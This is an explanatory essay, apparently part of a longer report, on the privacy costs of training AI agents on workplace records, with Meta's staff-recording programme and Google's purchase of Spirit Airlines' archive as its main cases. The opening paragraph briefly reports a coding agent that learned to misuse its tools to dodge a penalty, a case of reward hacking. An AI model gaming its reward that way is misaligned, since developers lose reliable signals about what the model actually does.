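The disagreement is mostly about whether people can keep repairing a reward faster than a system finds ways around it. These experiments can't settle that, because Byrnes is concerned with far more capable systems. But Cursor's coding agent, which learned to misuse its tools to avoid a penalty, shows that the problem already exists in a mild form and that developers can fix it when they notice it.

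Measured consequences such as corrections, cancelled subscriptions and lawsuits would reveal mistakes that no recording of the magazine editor could show. An AI editor that ran the article about the litigious company would soon learn from a lawsuit why she had held it. But these measures would be little help in judging whether an article was worth publishing, and a system that learned only from them could score very well by never printing anything that might upset anyone.

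## Who can record this behaviour, and what does privacy remove?

A magazine might not need its editor's permission to train an AI system on her work. In the United States, employers can generally monitor the computers they own, and they own most of what their staff write on them. Staff can still resist, as they did in two well-publicized cases in 2026, when Meta tried to record its employees and when Google bought the internal messages of an airline that had shut down.

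### Meta records its own staff

In April 2026 Meta told its American staff that it would record how they used their work laptops. The software logged mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and took occasional screenshots. According to Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’*, it ran on approved applications including Gmail, Google Chat and a code editor, and covered both temporary workers and full-time employees. Meta called the programme the Model Capability Initiative, and said it would use the recordings to train AI and not to assess performance.

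Meta gave two different reasons for wanting the data. *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the internal announcement said AI models were good at research and coding but still struggled with basics such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* describes leaked audio in which Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told staff that models learn from "watching really smart people do things", and that Meta's employees were on average significantly more intelligent than the contractors it could hire instead. Demonstrating a dropdown menu doesn't take unusual intelligence, so if Zuckerberg meant what he said, Meta wanted its employees' judgement, which is much harder to separate from their private conversations.

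Employees immediately asked how to opt out. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, replied that they couldn't on a work laptop. When they worried about the software monitoring Gmail, he suggested they might avoid checking personal email at work, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Meta was also about to lay off roughly 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, and some employees suspected they were training their replacements. More than 1,800 eventually signed a petition to scrap the programme.

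In June, Meta let employees pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time, according to a memo described in *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash* (Tolomia, 2026). Three groups could opt out entirely: remote workers with slow connections, people who regularly handled sensitive information, and people who couldn't easily keep their laptops charged, since the software had been draining the batteries.

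Later that month, an engineer discovered that anyone at Meta could access data from the programme. An internal notice listed 45,000 exposed tables, which contained private conversations, transcriptions and performance information. One employee said the tables also held tax and medical records, according to Quartz (2026). Bosworth had earlier described the data as "tightly controlled". NDTV Profit's *Meta Puts Employee Input Tracking Programme On Indefinite Hold* reports that he now blamed misconfigured access lists. Meta found no sign that any employee had improperly opened the data, but it suspended the programme on 22 June.

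Meta had not restarted the programme by mid-September, but said that it had not cancelled it permanently and that taking part would be optional if it came back. It is unclear whether the recordings were useful. According to NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*, a Meta manager said in July that the company hadn't trained its latest models on them, while Bosworth said that month that the data had been more useful than Meta expected. Both statements could be true if Meta had only experimented with the data, but it hasn't explained what it did.

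### Google buys an airline's archive

Spirit Airlines, a low-cost American carrier, stopped flying in May 2026 and began selling its remaining assets. In August, Google won a bankruptcy auction for the airline's internal data with a bid of $10 million. Mercor, an AI recruiting company, had offered $7.5 million (Hong, 2026, *‘Adding insult to injury’*). The archive included emails, Microsoft Teams messages, spreadsheets and calendars. It also included about 30 million lines of code, human resources and project management records, and more than 175,000 employee records, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). The sale excluded Spirit's 97.5 million passenger profiles.

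Reports differ on how much Google bought. Most reports, and the members of Congress who objected to the sale, put it at roughly 100 million emails and 500 million Teams messages. A WIRED report, reposted by HeadTopics as *Google Wanted Spirit Airlines Data*, gives 1.99 billion emails and 664 million Teams messages, with some records going back to 1986. The larger email figure may count each recipient's copy separately, but that is a guess.

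The Association of Flight Attendants-CWA objected in bankruptcy court that the sale agreement protected customers, although most of the data was about employees. It did not ask the court to stop the sale. Google replied that it would receive no personal information, because a third party would remove it first. The union argued that this did not address its objection. In a passage quoted in AirlineGeeks' *Flight Attendants Oppose Sale of Spirit’s Data to Google*, it said that disciplinary letters, requests for leave and complaints about scheduling remain sensitive employment information even without the employee's name.

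In October, a privacy ombudsman recommended that the court approve the sale without passengers' personal information. Later that month, 121 members of Congress raised concerns and, according to CNA, asked Google to exclude employee information as far as possible. A trade body for airlines worried that selling safety records would make staff less willing to report safety problems.

Google then accepted stricter terms, and the union withdrew its objection on 9 November. These are the main ones, from Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*, Shepardson, in *Google agrees to addition privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale*, and HeadTopics:

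- The sale excludes health and medical records, alcohol and drug test results, identity documents, and records of safety, discipline, investigations and labour relations.
- A company called Tonic AI removes information that could identify people from the rest before Google gets it.
- An independent assessor, chosen in consultation with the union, checks the result.
- Google must keep the data confidential and must not try to work out who anyone is.
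- Google can back out if the cleaning shrinks the assets by more than 8%.

Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November. Ari Ezra Waldman, a law professor, called the settlement "a pretty good outcome" for employees, though he suggested that banning such sales might be easier. But Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs a privacy company, told Smalley that whenever someone copies, licenses or steals a dataset like this, somebody finds a way to connect the data points. The union plans to demand protections for workers' data in its contracts with other airlines, so the next archive may come with more restrictions.

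### What work costs to buy

In 2026, companies are selling archives that had been stored for decades. As recently as 2024, Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work, said that no pool of really valuable data for training agents was "just sitting around anywhere". Most of what outsiders know about this market comes from the brokers, who benefit if it looks large. SimpleClosure's count of its archive deals, for example, doesn't measure the archives' quality. Spirit's sale is more informative because it involved competing bids and a judge.

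If Google bought 600 million messages, it paid about 1.7 cents for each, or less than half a cent if the higher count is right. Human demonstrations in the OpenCUA project cost about $1.45 per computer task, so $10 million would have paid for almost seven million of them. Google may have thought the messages were a better buy because they came from people doing real work.

Records are also easier to buy from companies that have shut down. A working magazine might refuse to sell because it needs to protect its sources, keep its plans from competitors and retain its staff, while a bankrupt one has creditors to repay. Buyers will therefore get records from many failed companies and few successful ones, unless they are large enough to use their own records, as Google did when it trained a version of Gemini for its programmers.

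Developers can also ask individuals for their past work. In early 2026, OpenAI reportedly asked contractors to remove anything confidential from real files from previous jobs and then upload them. This provides real work faster than an auction does, but a contractor's former employer usually owns that work, and the contractor has to judge what is confidential. If the magazine editor uploaded her notes on the article she held, she would have to delete the part about the threatened lawsuit.

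Open datasets are free to use, but they still raise privacy problems. The best-known collection of workplace email comes from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A federal regulator published the messages during an investigation, and researchers still use a version with about half a million emails from some 150 people, most of them senior managers. None of them had agreed to the publication, and the researchers who distribute the dataset later deleted some messages at employees' request.

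### What the law allows

American law gives employees little control over how their work is recorded and used. An employer generally owns the copyright in what its staff write as part of their jobs. Meta's employees had agreed to monitoring of their work devices when they joined, according to Biometric Update's *Meta tracks employee keystroke data for agentic AI model training*. The United States has no general federal privacy law. Some states, including Connecticut and Delaware, require employers to give notice of electronic monitoring, as TechTarget's *Meta's AI training with keystrokes* explains, but notice doesn't give employees a right to refuse. California gives employees some rights over the personal information that larger companies hold about them.

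Bankruptcy law has a similar gap. It provides for an ombudsman when a company wants to sell certain personal information about its customers, but it defines that information as what people give to get a product or service, so what a flight attendant writes to her manager isn't covered. This helps explain why the first version of the Spirit deal included such careful protections for passengers. According to Law360's *Union In Uncharted Territory With Spirit Data Deal Objection*, experts thought the union's objection raised new legal questions, most of which the court never had to answer because the two sides settled.

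In Europe, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent counts only if the person is free to refuse. The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) points out that this makes consent at work doubtful, because employers have so much power over their staff. An employer can rely on other grounds, such as a legitimate business interest, but must then show that the recording is necessary and that the employees' interests don't outweigh its own. An employer that logged everyone's keystrokes to teach an AI about dropdown menus would struggle to show this. Meta ran its programme only in the United States.

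Whether an AI company can train on what people do in its product depends mostly on what kind of account they have. By late 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user turned this off, but by default they did not train on business customers' data. Cursor, which makes programming tools, offers a privacy mode that keeps customers' code out of training. So when the editor asks a chatbot for help, her corrections may improve the next model if she uses her own account, but probably won't if she uses the magazine's business account. As a result, the logs that AI companies can learn from contain plenty of work by people on their own, and much less from organisations that need to keep their work confidential.

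### Why removing names isn't enough

Removing a name does little if the rest of the message points to one person. Suppose an airline has 10,000 employees, and an anonymous message mentions that its writer works in Denver, does crew scheduling, and was on leave in the first week of March. If one employee in 10 works in Denver, one in 50 does crew scheduling and one in 20 was on leave that week, and these facts are unrelated, the number of people who fit is

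10,000 × 1/10 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 1

A magazine is worse still. It has one editor, and her name is printed in every issue.

The cleaner could also remove the town, the job and the dates, but those details are much of what makes the archive worth buying. Google's agreement calls for the cleaned data to keep its "referential integrity", meaning related records stay connected. HotHardware's *Google Scavenges The Corpse Of Spirit Airlines To Train AI* explains that an agent learning to do long tasks needs the links between an email, the support ticket it led to and the code change that fixed the problem. The union objected because the same links could let somebody trace a confidential record to a person.

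The cleaner might replace a writer's name with "Person 17" wherever it appears. A model could then learn that Person 17 hands in thin drafts and fixes them when pushed, which is the sort of thing the editor has in mind when she reads one. But anyone who identifies Person 17 from a single message can read everything else recorded about him. If the cleaner used a new label in every message, he would be much safer, but the model could no longer tell that the thin drafts came from the same writer.

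A model trained on the data may later reproduce whatever the cleaner misses. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early language model, to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training text word for word, including people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some of these passages had been in only one document. Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data, which is a problem with email because each reply tends to quote all the earlier messages. Developers can remove duplicates and block some outputs, but neither step guarantees that a model won't reveal a particular secret.

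### Privacy with a guarantee

Differential privacy does offer a guarantee, and it holds whatever an attacker already knows. The developer adds random noise during training, so that changing any one person's records would make little difference to which model comes out. Suppose that two collections, D and D′, differ only in one person's records. For every possible set of models S, the method ensures that

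P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S)

The smaller ε is, the stronger the protection. When ε is 0.1, one probability can be at most about 11% higher than the other. When ε is 1, it can be up to 2.7 times the other, and when ε is 8, almost 3,000 times.

How much this costs depends on how many people are in the data. Take a much simpler job than training a model, which is to estimate the average share of drafts that editors return. Each editor's share is between 0 and 1, so changing one editor's records can move the average of n editors by at most 1/n. The standard method then adds noise with an average size of

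1/(n × ε)

With ε at 1, the noise averages 0.001 for a thousand editors, 0.1 for ten, and 1 for a single editor. The answer must be between 0 and 1, so noise that large makes the answer for a single editor useless.

Differential privacy ensures that a model would come out almost the same whatever any one person's records contained, so the model learns almost nothing from that person in particular. It therefore works well for habits that thousands of people share, such as how they file expenses. But a magazine that wants a model to copy the standards of one exceptional editor can't also give her this protection, and no better method would change that.

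Developers sometimes protect each message instead of each person, which needs less noise. But the protection weakens as a person's messages add up. If the editor wrote 1,000 messages, each with an ε of 0.1, the guarantee for all of them together has an ε of 100, which is effectively no protection.

Another approach, on-device or federated learning, keeps the recordings on each person's laptop. The laptop calculates how the model should change to predict its owner's actions better, and sends only that change to a server, which averages the changes from many laptops. Meta could not have exposed 45,000 tables of staff data if it had used this approach, because it wouldn't have collected them in one place. However, the changes can reveal something about the recordings, so developers often need to add noise as well. Developers also can't look at the recordings to remove failed attempts or correct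 wrong labels. The laptops also have to do a lot of the computing, and Meta's software drained laptop batteries just by recording.

### What the missing records contained

All of these protections remove some kinds of records more than others. The Spirit deal took out disciplinary letters, medical records, investigations and safety reports. A supervisor who writes a disciplinary letter has to decide whether a flight attendant was careless or exhausted, whether her record should count in her favour, and what would be fair to her colleagues. No quick test can confirm that the supervisor got it right. Most of the remaining messages are probably about things like rosters, invoices and meeting times.

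The 8% clause limits how much the cleaning can remove if Google is to stay bound by the deal, but a small part of an archive can contain a large share of its hard decisions. For example, an archive of 1,000 messages might have 20 in disciplinary and medical files. If ten of those 20 involve a hard decision, and so do ten of the other 980, deleting the files removes 2% of the messages and half of the hard decisions.

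Those numbers are invented. The exclusions are real, but the claim that they remove a disproportionate amount of judgement is inferred from the purpose of such files. Many disciplinary letters are form letters, and a medical record may contain only test results. Spirit's managers also used judgement outside those files, when they had to decide which routes to drop and how to get crews home after a snowstorm. A list of exclusions like Spirit's would leave most of that material in the recordings.

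Meta's pause button is weaker evidence, because WIRED's example of a reason to use it is scheduling a personal appointment, and an AI developer loses nothing by not recording that. The full exemption for people who regularly handle sensitive information matters more, because it can remove whole jobs from the recordings. Lawyers, investigators and human resources staff are the most likely to qualify. If Meta brings the programme back and makes it optional, people who do sensitive work would also have the most reason not to volunteer.

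The loss is therefore likely to be worst for tasks where the aim is to treat people well. A company that wanted an AI system to run a fair hiring process would need a record of what interviewers said about the candidates, and a privacy review would probably remove those remarks first. The review would keep most of an editor's comments on drafts but remove the lawyer's email about the threatened lawsuit, because a company that shows its legal advice to outsiders can lose the right to keep it confidential in court.

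Removing part of a record can also do more harm than removing all of it. Suppose a flight attendant tells her manager about a heart condition, and he takes her off overnight flights. If someone cleaning the data for privacy deletes her message but leaves the new roster, the archive contains a decision with no visible reason. The clerk's payments without her phone calls had the same problem, but here the reason was recorded and then removed. A system that learns from the roster may infer a false pattern.

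Developers could reduce this problem by having the cleaner leave a marker wherever it deletes something. A system could then learn that the manager had a reason it can't see, and that in a similar case it should ask. But a marker can also give a secret away. If one labelled "medical" sits next to a change in one person's roster, her colleagues can infer that the change had a medical reason.
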